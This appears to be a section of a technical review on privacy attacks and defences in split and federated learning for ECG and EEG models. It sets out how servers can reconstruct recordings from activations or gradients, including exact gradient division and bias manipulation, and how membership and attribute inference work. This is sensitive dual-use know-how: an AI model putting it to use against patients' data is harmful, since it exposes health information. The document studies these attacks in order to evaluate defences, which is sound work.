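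Moving the cut deeper into the network is therefore an unreliable defence. Deeper layers discard more detail, but the protection varies with the network and the task, according to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024). Keeping the design of the client's layers secret may not help much either. The survey describes an attack, PCAT, that imitates client layers of unknown design using data for the same task and saved copies of the server's own layers. Shabbir and colleagues add that a server can use this kind of attack unchanged against several clients at once.

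### False gradients

A server that breaks the protocol can reshape the client's layers instead of imitating them. In feature-space hijacking, which *Unleashing the Tiger* introduced, the server first uses public data to train its own encoder, which turns recordings into activations, and a decoder, which turns activations back into recordings. The server also trains a discriminator to distinguish its encoder's activations from the client's.

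The server replaces the usual gradient of the classification loss with one that trains the client's layers to produce activations the discriminator cannot distinguish from the encoder's. The client applies these gradients as usual, and after enough steps the server's decoder can reconstruct the client's inputs from its activations. *Unleashing the Tiger* recovered photographs of faces this way.

The hospital might notice the attack, because its layers are no longer learning to classify anything. Yao and Li argue that the damage to the model makes such attacks easy to detect, but how easy probably depends on the variant of split learning. In U-shaped split learning, the hospital computes the loss itself and would see that it was not falling. In plain split learning, the server computes the loss and could report a false one, so the hospital would have to test the model's predictions some other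 way, and the server might already have the recordings by then.

| Attack | What the server needs | Can the client notice? | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Recordings paired with their activations | No, unless the attacker has to send queries | ECGs, from embeddings of large models |
| UnSplit | The design of the client's layers | No | Images of digits, clothing and objects |
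| FORA | Public data of a similar kind | No | Images |
| SDAR | Similar data for the same task | No | Small photographs, in plain and U-shaped split learning |
| Feature-space hijacking | Similar public data, and control of the gradients | Possibly, because the model fails to learn its task | Photographs of faces |

### Why a gradient can contain the recording

A federated server never receives activations, but it can sometimes calculate a layer's input from the gradient. A neuron in a fully connected layer computes

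z = w(1)·x(1) + w(2)·x(2) + … + b,

where b, the bias, is a constant that training also adjusts. Let c be the rate at which the loss changes with z. Increasing w(k) by a small amount changes z by x(k) times that amount, and increasing b changes z by the same amount as b. The gradients are therefore

∂E/∂w(k) = c·x(k) and ∂E/∂b = c.

Dividing one by the other gives x(k) exactly, and the server does not need to know c. *Recover User's Private Training Image Data by Gradient in Federated Learning* credits Phong and colleagues with publishing this result in 2017.

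Suppose a hospital trains on a single heartbeat with three samples, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. It sends the server the weight gradients 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20 and the bias gradient 0.5. The server recovers the samples by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient.

If the batch also contains a second beat, with samples 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 and a c of 0.25, the hospital sends the averages over the two beats, 0.0875, 0.2875 and 0.1125 for the weights and 0.375 for the bias. Dividing the weight averages by the bias average gives about 0.23, 0.77 and 0.30, a blend of the two beats that matches neither. If the second beat's c were −0.25, the result would be 0.1, 1.3 and 0.7. The server could reject this second result because rescaled beats never exceed 1.

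The heartbeat network starts with convolutional layers, where the same calculation gives a blur even for a single beat. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient for each weight adds up contributions from the whole beat:

∂E/∂w(k) = Σ c(i)·x(i+k).

The network's third layer is fully connected, and its input is the 512 activations that the client would send in split learning. If a hospital trained on one beat and sent the gradient, the server could recover those activations by dividing the layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. It would then be better placed to reconstruct the beat than a server in split learning, because it also has the filters that produced the activations.

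It is harder for the server to reconstruct recordings from real updates, which can combine many training steps. A hospital with 6,000 beats and batches of 32 takes 188 steps in one epoch and sends only the total change in its model weights. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) point out in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* that most attacks assume a single step.

### Taking a batch apart

Averaging protects the beats in a batch only if every neuron responds to several of them. With an ordinary ReLU, a beat that makes a neuron's pre-activation z negative contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one beat in the batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that beat exactly.

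*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) uses each recovered input to recover others. The server runs the recovered input through its copy of the network to compute what that input added to each neuron's gradient. This requires the label, so the server tries each class and keeps the one that fits. This check also rules out false candidates, because no label fits a blend of several inputs. The server then subtracts the recovered input's contribution, which may leave another neuron's gradient with a contribution from only one input, which the server can then recover.

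In the two-beat example, suppose another neuron responds only to the first beat and so reveals it. The first beat's share of the averaged gradients is 0.05, 0.225 and 0.10 for the weights and 0.25 for the bias. Subtracting this share leaves 0.0375, 0.0625 and 0.0125 for the weights and 0.125 for the bias. Dividing the remaining weight gradients by the remaining bias gradient gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, which is the second beat.

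Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a network with two fully connected layers and 1,000 neurons in the first. The server was honest-but-curious and saw the gradient from one training step. These are the shares of each batch that it recovered exactly:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
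| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |

Recovery drops sharply beyond a certain batch size because too few neurons respond to a single input. A dishonest server can prevent this by choosing the first layer's biases so that more neurons respond to only a few inputs. Using one batch of similar data to help choose the biases, such a server recovered all the motion data in batches of up to 512.

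The attack recovered unusual inputs first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before it stalled, mostly images that were darker or otherwise unlike the rest. If the same is true of ECGs, patients with rare heartbeat shapes would be the most exposed.

The paper's summary describes the network as "honestly trained", but the experiments with an honest-but-curious server used freshly randomised weights, as in the first round of federated learning. Whether the attack works as well after many rounds has not been tested. The attack also requires a fully connected first layer with an ordinary ReLU. With a leaky ReLU, every input contributes something to every neuron, so no neuron isolates a single input. The heartbeat network meets neither requirement, because it uses leaky ReLUs and begins with a convolutional layer. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future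 work.

### Searching for an input that fits

For networks where no exact calculation works, the server can search instead. It makes up an input, computes the gradient that this input would produce, and adjusts it until the result matches the gradient from the client. If g(x) is the gradient for a guess x and g* is the one received, a common version of the search minimises

1 − g(x)·g* / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖) + λR(x).

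The fraction measures whether the two gradients point in the same direction. R(x) penalises inputs that look unnatural, usually because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested whether gradient inversion works on modern image models. They gave the attacker favourable conditions: one image per batch, one training step, and the correct label. Of five models trained on ImageNet, the attack recovered an image with recognisable structure from only one, Swin-T. When they added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction from Swin-T was also noise.

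Small design choices in a network made a large difference to whether attacks worked. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance in the current batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier attacks were impractical when clients trained with batch normalisation in the normal way, and developed one that worked on medical images. Valadi and colleagues think these reconstructions depended heavily on medical images sharing a predictable structure. In their tests, one version of ResNet-18, a common image network, resisted the attack when batch normalisation used the current batch, but not when it used fixed averages. Another version, with the same layers in a different order, was vulnerable even when using the current batch.

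Batch normalisation can also leak information, because hospitals may share running averages in which the latest batch counts for 10%. The server already has the previous average, so it can calculate the latest batch's mean as ten times the new average minus nine times the old. If the average moved from 0.50 to 0.52, for example, the batch's mean was 0.70. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack, but still concluded that most models resisted it.

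They also examined why the search fails. They moved in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each point compared the step towards the image with ten random steps to see which improved the match most. For three normally trained models that detect objects in photographs, the best random step did better than the step towards the image in 88 to 97% of comparisons, so an attacker starting from noise would have almost nothing to guide the search.

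The study tested only one target image in each setting and assessed success partly by eye because the numerical score did not reliably reflect reconstruction quality. The recognisable Swin-T reconstruction scored 0.387, while a reconstruction with only faint traces of colour scored 0.343.

### Why the two results differ

The two studies seem to disagree about whether federated learning is safe, but they tested different things:

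| Condition | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Valadi and colleagues (ImageNet models) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers, the first fully connected | Modern deep image models |
| Weights | Freshly randomised | Trained |
| Method | Exact calculation | Search for a matching input |
| Images per batch | 64 to 1,024 | 1 or 2 |
| Result | 94.7% of images at a batch size of 128 | One partial reconstruction at batch size 1, none at 2 |

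Both assume that the server sees each client's own update from a single training step. They differ mainly in the network. A fully connected first layer puts the input directly into the gradient, whereas the layers in modern image models mix it first. Few people would choose the two-layer network to classify photographs, so the 94.7% is weak evidence about the risk to hospitals that train modern image models.

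Exact calculation matters more for models that read tables of measurements, which often begin with a fully connected layer. An ECG model that used 13 standard measurements, or an EEG model that used a few signal features, could be built that way. Valadi and colleagues left exact calculations out of their study because, they said, these typically require the server to tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have now shown that an honest-but-curious server can make such calculations without tampering if the first layer is suitable.

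The reassuring result from Valadi and colleagues does not cover ECG models either. They warn that the small convolutional networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Their conclusions also exclude attackers who know what typical data look like, and a server can use public collections to learn what typical heartbeats look like.

Other researchers disagree about how much protection realistic conditions give. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argue that servers can reconstruct data in realistic federated settings. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that even a dishonest server is not a serious threat, because clients can detect its changes to the weights by running statistical checks before training. Those checks predate the attack that alters only biases, so it is uncertain whether they would catch it.

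The dispute has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that someone might be able to reconstruct private information from the weights, though not easily, and the providers did not extend the project. The model used tables of patient data, so research on photographs could not have settled whether the authority was right.

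### Evidence from other time series

No published study appears to have reconstructed an ECG or EEG from federated gradients or from the activations of a split network. The nearest evidence comes from electricity meters and air-quality sensors. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that predict the next stretch of a time series from the previous one. In one dataset, the network used a day of electricity readings, taken every 15 minutes, to predict the next day's.

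Their server was honest-but-curious, knew the training settings and had some similar data. It used the search method, with a preference for series that repeat at regular intervals. They measured the error as an average percentage difference, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. These are the errors for one series per batch:

| Network | Electricity use | London smart meters | Air quality |
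|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Convolutional | 0.002 | Below 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Temporal convolutional, with dropout | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.509 |

Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, which makes the gradient harder to match. Networks that carry a memory from one reading to the next were also hard to invert.

The convolutional result is the most relevant to ECGs because it shows that convolution alone does not protect a single series from reconstruction. Larger batches made reconstruction less accurate. In a simpler version of the attack on the temporal convolutional network, the error for electricity use rose from 0.081 with one series to 0.471 with two and 0.554 with four. A batch of 32 heartbeats would presumably be even harder to reconstruct, though these experiments used other kinds of data and the networks were making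 forecasts, not diagnoses.

Methods designed for photographs did not always work on other signals. Penalising large jumps between neighbouring values makes a reconstructed photograph look cleaner, but even a light penalty raised the error in reconstructed electricity-use data from 0.002 to 0.029. The same penalty would probably flatten the sharp QRS complex in an ECG.

### Heartbeats compared with photographs

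The heartbeat network takes 128 numbers as input, while ImageNet models usually take about 150,000 for a colour image. Heartbeats also follow a common pattern, and the running example lines up every R peak. A server can therefore start from an average beat, which has no equivalent for photographs of everyday scenes, and work out only how this one differs.

That similarity also makes it harder to tell whether a reconstruction has succeeded. *No More Guessing* (2026) points out that an attacker can check a reconstructed image by eye, but that numerical records are much harder to check. A failed reconstruction of a photograph looks like noise, whereas a failed reconstruction of a heartbeat may look realistic even though it doesn't match any real person's heartbeat. The first blend in the three-sample example had this problem, since all its values were plausible.

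Small errors also matter more in an ECG than in a photograph. A viewer may still recognise what a photograph shows with SDAR's typical error of 0.16. In a beat rescaled to between 0 and 1, the same error could hide the P wave, which is usually far lower than the R peak, and the notches that distinguish one patient from another. The reconstruction might then reveal a bundle branch block, which changes the shape of the whole QRS complex, but be useless for identifying the patient.

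The similarity of heartbeats may help protect the beats in a mixed batch, because normal beats would tend to activate the same neurons, leaving few that respond to only one beat. This protection depends on the beats coming from different people. If the client is a smartwatch, every beat in the batch comes from the watch's owner, and a blend of them may come close to that person's typical heartbeat. Macierzanka and colleagues needed only one typical beat from each recording to recognise patients.

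## What a trained ECG model reveals about the people it was trained on

An attacker who cannot rebuild a patient's recording may still learn about the patient from the trained model. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's ECG and tries to find out whether the training data included that person. In attribute inference, the attacker uses a model's output for a person, such as an embedding, to estimate a fact about them, such as their age or an illness. Membership inference threatens only the people in the training data, while attribute inference works on anyone whose recording passes through the model.

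Membership inference is of little use to a server in split learning, because the server already receives the activations of every training beat. The attack is more useful to outsiders who can query the finished model and to hospitals in federated learning, which each end up with a complete copy of it.

### Why taking part can be sensitive

Membership in a training set can disclose different facts about a person, depending on how the developers chose the patients. Everyone in CHFDB, a public ECG dataset, has congestive heart failure, so learning that a person's ECG is in it reveals that diagnosis. Membership can also show that someone joined a particular study. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), it can also disclose the institution or place where someone received care.

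To test whether a person was in the training data, an attacker needs that person's ECG, which may already show heart failure. Membership therefore reveals most when a study selected people for something an ECG does not show well, such as HIV or a psychiatric illness.

### An attack on four ECG encoders

Membership inference relies on models treating their training data slightly differently from new data, for example by making smaller errors on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* describes how Wang, Khatibi and colleagues looked for this difference in four encoders, networks that turn an ECG into an embedding. All four learned from ECGs without diagnoses. Two of them, SimCLR and TS2Vec, are contrastive: they learned to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same ten seconds of ECG, and different embeddings to different stretches.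 The other two are masked autoencoders, which learned to fill in hidden parts of the signal. The researchers trained each encoder separately on five public datasets and gave the attacker three levels of access:

1. **A score.** The attacker sees one number for each ten-second stretch, such as the error in filling in the hidden parts, and averages the 50 scores that most suggest membership.
2. **Aggregated scores.** The attacker trains a small network on the mean, spread, maximum and 90th percentile of each person's scores.
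3. **Embeddings.** The attacker averages a person's embeddings and measures the distance to the five nearest people known to be in the training data.

The second and third attackers must already know some of the people in the training data.

For these attacks, the AUC measures how well the scores separate members from non-members, and 0.5 is still guessing. These are the AUCs for an attacker with embeddings:

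| Training data | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable recordings) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| LTDB (day-long recordings) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| MIT-BIH (arrhythmias) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Withholding embeddings did not always reduce the privacy risk. On BUTQDB, the score alone gave an AUC of 0.94 for the convolutional masked autoencoder, compared with 0.75 from its embeddings.

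An attacker who wants to be sure about particular people cares more about the true positive rate at 1% false positives than about AUC. This rate is the share of members the attack finds when its threshold is strict enough to flag only one non-member in 100. The two measures can rank models differently. On MIT-BIH, the score-only attack had a higher AUC against TS2Vec (0.65) than against the transformer (0.61), but at the strict threshold it found none of TS2Vec's members and 32% of the transformer's.

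On SHAREE, the best embedding attack identified 27.5% of members (people whose data was used in training) at a 1% false positive rate. If an attacker tried it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were members, it would flag about 27 members and 99 non-members, so only about one in five flagged people would be a member.

### Perfect scores from a handful of people

Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage is worst in small cohorts, but their smallest dataset, LTDB, does not fit this pattern, since its highest AUC with embeddings was 0.75. Judging by the number of ten-second stretches and the length of the recordings, LTDB has six or seven recordings, CHFDB about 15, BUTQDB at most 20 and SHAREE roughly 130.

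Such small groups also make the strict threshold almost meaningless. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% takes at least 100 non-members, but the researchers used only as many non-members as members, and split both into separate groups for training the attack, setting the threshold and testing. Many of the true positive rates for LTDB are 33.3% or 66.7%, as identifying one or two members out of three would give. Even a perfect AUC can be luck at this size, because random scores would perfectly separate three members from three non-members one time in 20.

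The researchers also report the attacker's "advantage", the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Every nonzero advantage is exactly 0.01 below the true positive rate, so they seem to have subtracted the target false positive rate rather than the measured one.

### A person or a recording device?

A larger problem is that the members and non-members came from different datasets, because the encoders were trained on nearly everyone in a dataset, which left few people from the same source for comparison. An attack could therefore succeed by recognising the device, the hospital or the disease group.

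The datasets differ in ways a network could easily detect. SHAREE's recordings were originally sampled 128 times a second and BUTQDB's 1,000 times. The researchers resampled everything to 250, but SHAREE's recordings still contain nothing above 64 Hz because resampling cannot restore the missing detail. This difference especially affects the embedding attack, which only measures whether a recording resembles others from the training dataset and so could succeed even if the encoder had not memorized any individual's data.

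Other research confirms that ECGs carry strong traces of their source. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources. A model given the ECG, age and sex identified the source correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that embeddings from general-purpose ECG models also separate by dataset, more strongly in some models than in others.

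The same flaw has misled researchers who study text and images. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks, which don't use the model, and beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined. In one test set, the members were Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members were from 2023 or later. A simple word count identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best attack that used the model had identified 43.2%.

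The choice of non-members can change how successful an attack appears. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) tested a language model trained on hospital notes. A simple attack on single notes had an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members came from the same collection as the members, and 0.81 when they came from another. A stronger attack, which compared the model with a second model trained on other text, hardly changed, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88. A good attack can therefore cancel out some of the difference between sources, but none of the three attacks on the ECG encoders uses a second model for comparison.

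Wang and colleagues acknowledge the confound, though elsewhere they say that mixing datasets removes trivial dataset cues. They argue that detecting a contributing hospital is itself a privacy risk. That is true if the hospital contributed every patient's ECGs, because recognising the hospital then reveals membership. If it contributed only half of them, the attack would also flag the other half as members. Someone who holds a person's ECG will also often know which hospital recorded it.

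### The DeepECG privacy test

*Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger models. Both learned to recognise 77 heart conditions from about a million ECGs of 184,210 patients at the Montreal Heart Institute. The attacker saw only the 77 predictions for each ECG and used them to train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to distinguish ECGs in the model's training data from other ECGs.

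The attack's AUC was below 0.6 when the other ECGs also came from Montreal, below 0.78 when they came from the German PTB collection, and above 0.95 when they came from MIMIC-IV or the UK Biobank. Only the Montreal comparison keeps the hospital constant, and it suggests weak leakage. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues attribute the attack's success to dataset characteristics. For a Canadian study of ageing, the attack on one model relied on predictions such as "No QRS". Since every beating heart produces QRS complexes, this prediction probably reflects how the signal was recorded or processed.

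One of the two models, DeepECG-SSL, had also trained on unlabelled ECGs from 112,902 MIMIC-IV patients in Boston. The attack learned to treat Montreal ECGs as members and MIMIC-IV ECGs as non-members, so it would probably have misclassified most of those Boston patients as non-members. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues call the results "re-identification rates", but the attack did not attach a name to any recording.

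The low Montreal figure does not prove that the model is safe. The random forest applied one rule to everyone, whereas the strongest attacks adjust for how easy each recording is to classify. An attacker might also be able to pick out a few patients reliably even though the AUC is near 0.6.

### What EEG embeddings reveal

Testing attribute inference does not require suitable non-members, but a fair test must train and evaluate the attack on different people. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested three EEG encoders (BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT) this way. The attack estimated spectral attributes, which describe how the signal's strength is divided between slow and fast brain waves. Tai measured the correlation between the estimates and the true values, then subtracted the best correlation obtained with random or shuffled embeddings, so that zero means no leakage. For people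 not used to train the attack, the average difference was between 0.28 and 0.45 in eight settings.

Spectral attributes reflect what the brain is doing. In a test on sleep recordings, an attacker could use LaBraM's embeddings to tell which of five sleep stages a new person was in with a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. Balanced accuracy was 91% for telling whether the person was asleep or awake. These tests were small, with eight people for training and five for testing.

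An attack built for one encoder also worked on the others after a linear conversion between their embeddings. Changing the encoder may therefore give little protection against an attacker who has already built a decoder, although the attacker would need recordings that had passed through both encoders to work out the conversion.

Membership inference was weaker, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.70. But Tai attacked only small classifiers trained on top of the encoders, so these figures do not show whether the encoders reveal whose EEGs they were originally trained on.

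Tai did not recover any EEG waveforms, but this is not evidence that recovery is impossible. Tai checked for raw copying by looking for near-duplicates among neighbouring stretches of the original recordings, and did not train a decoder to rebuild the signal. Lee and colleagues trained such decoders for ECG embeddings, and the rebuilt ECGs kept most of the information about disease.

An attacker who had labelled examples from people could also use embeddings to identify them. With BIOT's embeddings, 95% of recording stretches were matched to the right person out of 20, but the labelled examples and the stretches being matched came from the same recording run, which makes matching easier. In the sleep data, only 20% of stretches were matched to the right person out of 13 using LaBraM's embeddings.

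### Sharing embeddings in place of recordings

A hospital that shares ECG embeddings instead of recordings still discloses health information. The embeddings are useful because they carry signs of disease, and anyone with enough labelled examples can train a model to detect those signs. The same is true of activations in split learning. An embedding that passes one kind of privacy test can still fail another, since it might reveal a patient's age without revealing whether the patient was in the training data.

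A study of chest X-rays gives direct evidence that these risks are separate. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured how clearly embeddings showed each patient's age, sex and race, and how easily an attacker could tell whether that patient was in the training data. The two were almost unrelated, and removing most of the demographic information left membership leakage unchanged. The classifier's size and how long it was trained mattered much more. With the same embeddings, membership attacks had an AUC of 0.69 against a simple classifier and 0.91 against a larger one, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate on new patients.

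### A test that would settle it for ECGs

The X-ray study also avoids the confound that spoils the ECG results. Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the same 10,500 patients, so every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. For each X-ray, they compared the scores from the classifiers that had trained on it with the scores from those that had not. The hospital and the machine cannot explain any difference, because the image is the same on both sides. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUC for that image is

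Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

Repeating this with 200 ECG encoders like DeepECG-SSL would take more than seven years on three graphics processors, because the first stage of training that model took 14 days on the same number. Using smaller or fewer encoders would still be informative.

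An easier test is already possible. DeepECG-SSL was trained on 70% of the MIMIC-IV patients, and its developers balanced them with the held-out 30% by age, sex and diagnosis. They could use the model's embeddings to try to tell the two groups apart, and check whether a blind classifier given only the ECGs can do the same. If the attack succeeded and the blind classifier failed, the encoder would be revealing which patients it was trained on, not which hospital they came from.

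Privacy tests should also give the attacker a different ECG from the one used in training, since a real attacker would often have a different one. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when their health has changed. An attacker might therefore succeed with a new recording. The same shift could harm the patient without any attack, because the prediction may reflect their past records and miss a new illness.

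Any such test should report what share of the people it flags were actually in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examined the attack behind the X-ray study's method. Against models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, a much smaller share of the examples it flagged were members once members were a realistic minority. The training examples it flagged at very strict thresholds also changed from one run to the next. If the same happened with ECGs, a single run would not reliably show which recordings are most exposed.

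## What the protective methods remove and what they cost

A hospital can protect its patients by sending less information, adding random noise, altering the ECG before sharing it, or encrypting the data it sends. Encryption and noise can come with mathematical guarantees, but in ECG experiments both have greatly reduced accuracy or greatly increased time or data traffic. The survey *Oops!... They Stole it Again* rates the privacy of cryptographic methods for split learning as high and the privacy of all other kinds as medium.

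### Sending less of the heartbeat

The simplest change is to move the cut deeper into the network, so the hospital runs more layers. Abuadbba and colleagues increased the client's convolutional layers from two to eight and left the server's part unchanged. The distance correlation between the heartbeat and the channel most similar to it fell only from 0.89 to 0.69.

The extra layers mainly changed channels that already looked unlike the heartbeat. The dynamic time warping distance from the heartbeat grew about 84 times for the two least similar channels, but only about five times for the two most similar, which leak the most. Cutting the network at a deeper layer also reduces accuracy and gives the hospital more computing to do, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing split learning.

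A hospital can instead train its layers to produce activations that look less like the input. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed adding the distance correlation R to the training objective:

E + α·R(x, A),

where E is the classification loss, x the input, A the activations and α the weight of the penalty. Abuadbba and colleagues say this approach works for image networks because they have many layers before the cut. A heartbeat network with two or three layers has little room to adjust, so the penalty does little and lowers accuracy. A low score would not rule out reconstruction anyway, as *Unleashing the Tiger* showed with photographs.

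LightSplit, the method that Cihangiroglu and colleagues published in May 2026, discards part of the activations. Before training, the server draws a random matrix R whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and sends it to every client. The client multiplies its activations z by this matrix and sends only the shorter list

z̃ = Rᵀz.

Suppose there are two activations and R is the single column (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 5 and 0 give 0.6·5 + 0.8·0 = 3, and activations of 1 and 3 also give 3. A server that receives a 3 cannot determine which pair produced it. The server can still classify records if the random projection keeps enough numbers, because the projection then approximately preserves the distances between them.

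The researchers tested LightSplit on images only. When LightSplit sent only one-eighth of the numbers, the similarity between the original photographs and those rebuilt by the SDAR attack fell from 0.83 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two other attacks, FORA and UnSplit, also produced worse images. Total traffic for five clients over 100 epochs would fall from 152.6 to 19.1 gigabytes.

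Accuracy fell by 0.5% to 13.7% of its original value, depending on the images and the compression. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the better version kept only about 88% of the original accuracy at 32-fold compression, although the paper's summary gives a figure of more than 95% for compression up to that level.

Projection may protect heartbeats less well than photographs because heartbeats are much more alike. Cihangiroglu and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and they cite work showing that an attacker with a good model of typical signals can recover one from few measurements. An eightfold projection of the heartbeat network's 512 activations would still send 64 numbers for each 128-sample beat, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues could estimate age and sex from 80 numbers.

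LightSplit also has an optional training penalty that pulls records of the same class closer together, which can hide details specific to one patient. But with ECGs the classes are diagnoses, so the penalty would make it easier for the server to see which patients share a diagnosis.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an attacker sees. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as a training run with added noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

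Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, which researchers usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker suspects that a certain ECG is in the training data. If δ is zero, seeing the result can multiply the odds of that suspicion by at most e^ε:

| ε | e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
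|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1 the attacker can learn little, while at ε = 10 the guarantee allows the attacker to become nearly certain. These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that treats an ε of 1 or less as strong protection.

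### Noise on the activations

In split learning, a hospital can add noise to its activations before sending them, usually with the Laplace mechanism. The noise has an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that a different input could change an activation. If an activation lies between 0 and 1, the average size is 0.1 at ε = 10 and 1 at ε = 1, which is as large as the activation's range.

Abuadbba and colleagues tried this on the heartbeat network with ε between 10 and 1. At ε = 1, the noise hid the shape of the beat in every channel, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50%. That is better than the 22.7% accuracy of always naming one of the larger classes, but too low for clinical use.

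The guarantee also weakens each time the client sends data about the same beat, because the values of ε add up. In the heartbeat network, the client sends each training beat's activations 400 times, so adding fresh noise at ε = 1 each time could bring the total for one beat to 400. The server could also average the 400 noisy copies, which would shrink the noise about 20-fold, though the underlying activations change somewhat as training updates the client's layers.

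### Protecting a heartbeat does not protect a patient

The definition protects whatever counts as one record. If a record is a heartbeat, the guarantee limits what an attacker can learn from any single beat, but patients contribute many. The heartbeat dataset has 26,490 beats from 47 people, or about 564 each. Replacing one patient's data means changing 564 records, and each change can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. The bound for the patient is therefore

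ε(patient) = 564 · ε(beat).

With ε = 1 per beat, an attacker's odds about the patient could rise by a factor of e^564, a number with 245 digits. To guarantee ε = 1 for the whole patient in this way, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.0018 per beat, but the heartbeat network was already close to useless at ε = 1 per beat.

The problem is also practical, because a server that knew which beats came from the same patient could average their activations and shrink the noise by a factor of about 24 (the square root of 564). This would start to reveal the patient's typical beat, which can be enough to recognise someone.

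A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's recordings as one record and limiting their combined influence on the model. The noise must then be large enough to hide a patient's entire contribution, so the method needs many patients. That much noise would ruin almost any model trained on 47 patients, but the method is much more feasible with hundreds of thousands.

### Noise during training

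Federated hospitals usually add noise to gradients, with a method called DP-SGD:

1. The hospital computes a separate gradient g for each recording in the batch.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size B:

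g̃ = (1/B) · ( Σ g·min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise ).

The limit restricts how much any one recording can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the final ε. Because the hospital adds the noise before sending anything out, the noise protects against the server, the other hospitals and anyone who later obtains the model.

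Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, tested this on PTB-XL with ten simulated hospitals. Their networks learn to reproduce normal ECGs and flag any ECG that they reproduce badly. These are the AUCs for two network designs:

| ε | Variational autoencoder | Convolutional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.741 | 0.731 |
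| 24 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| 8 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

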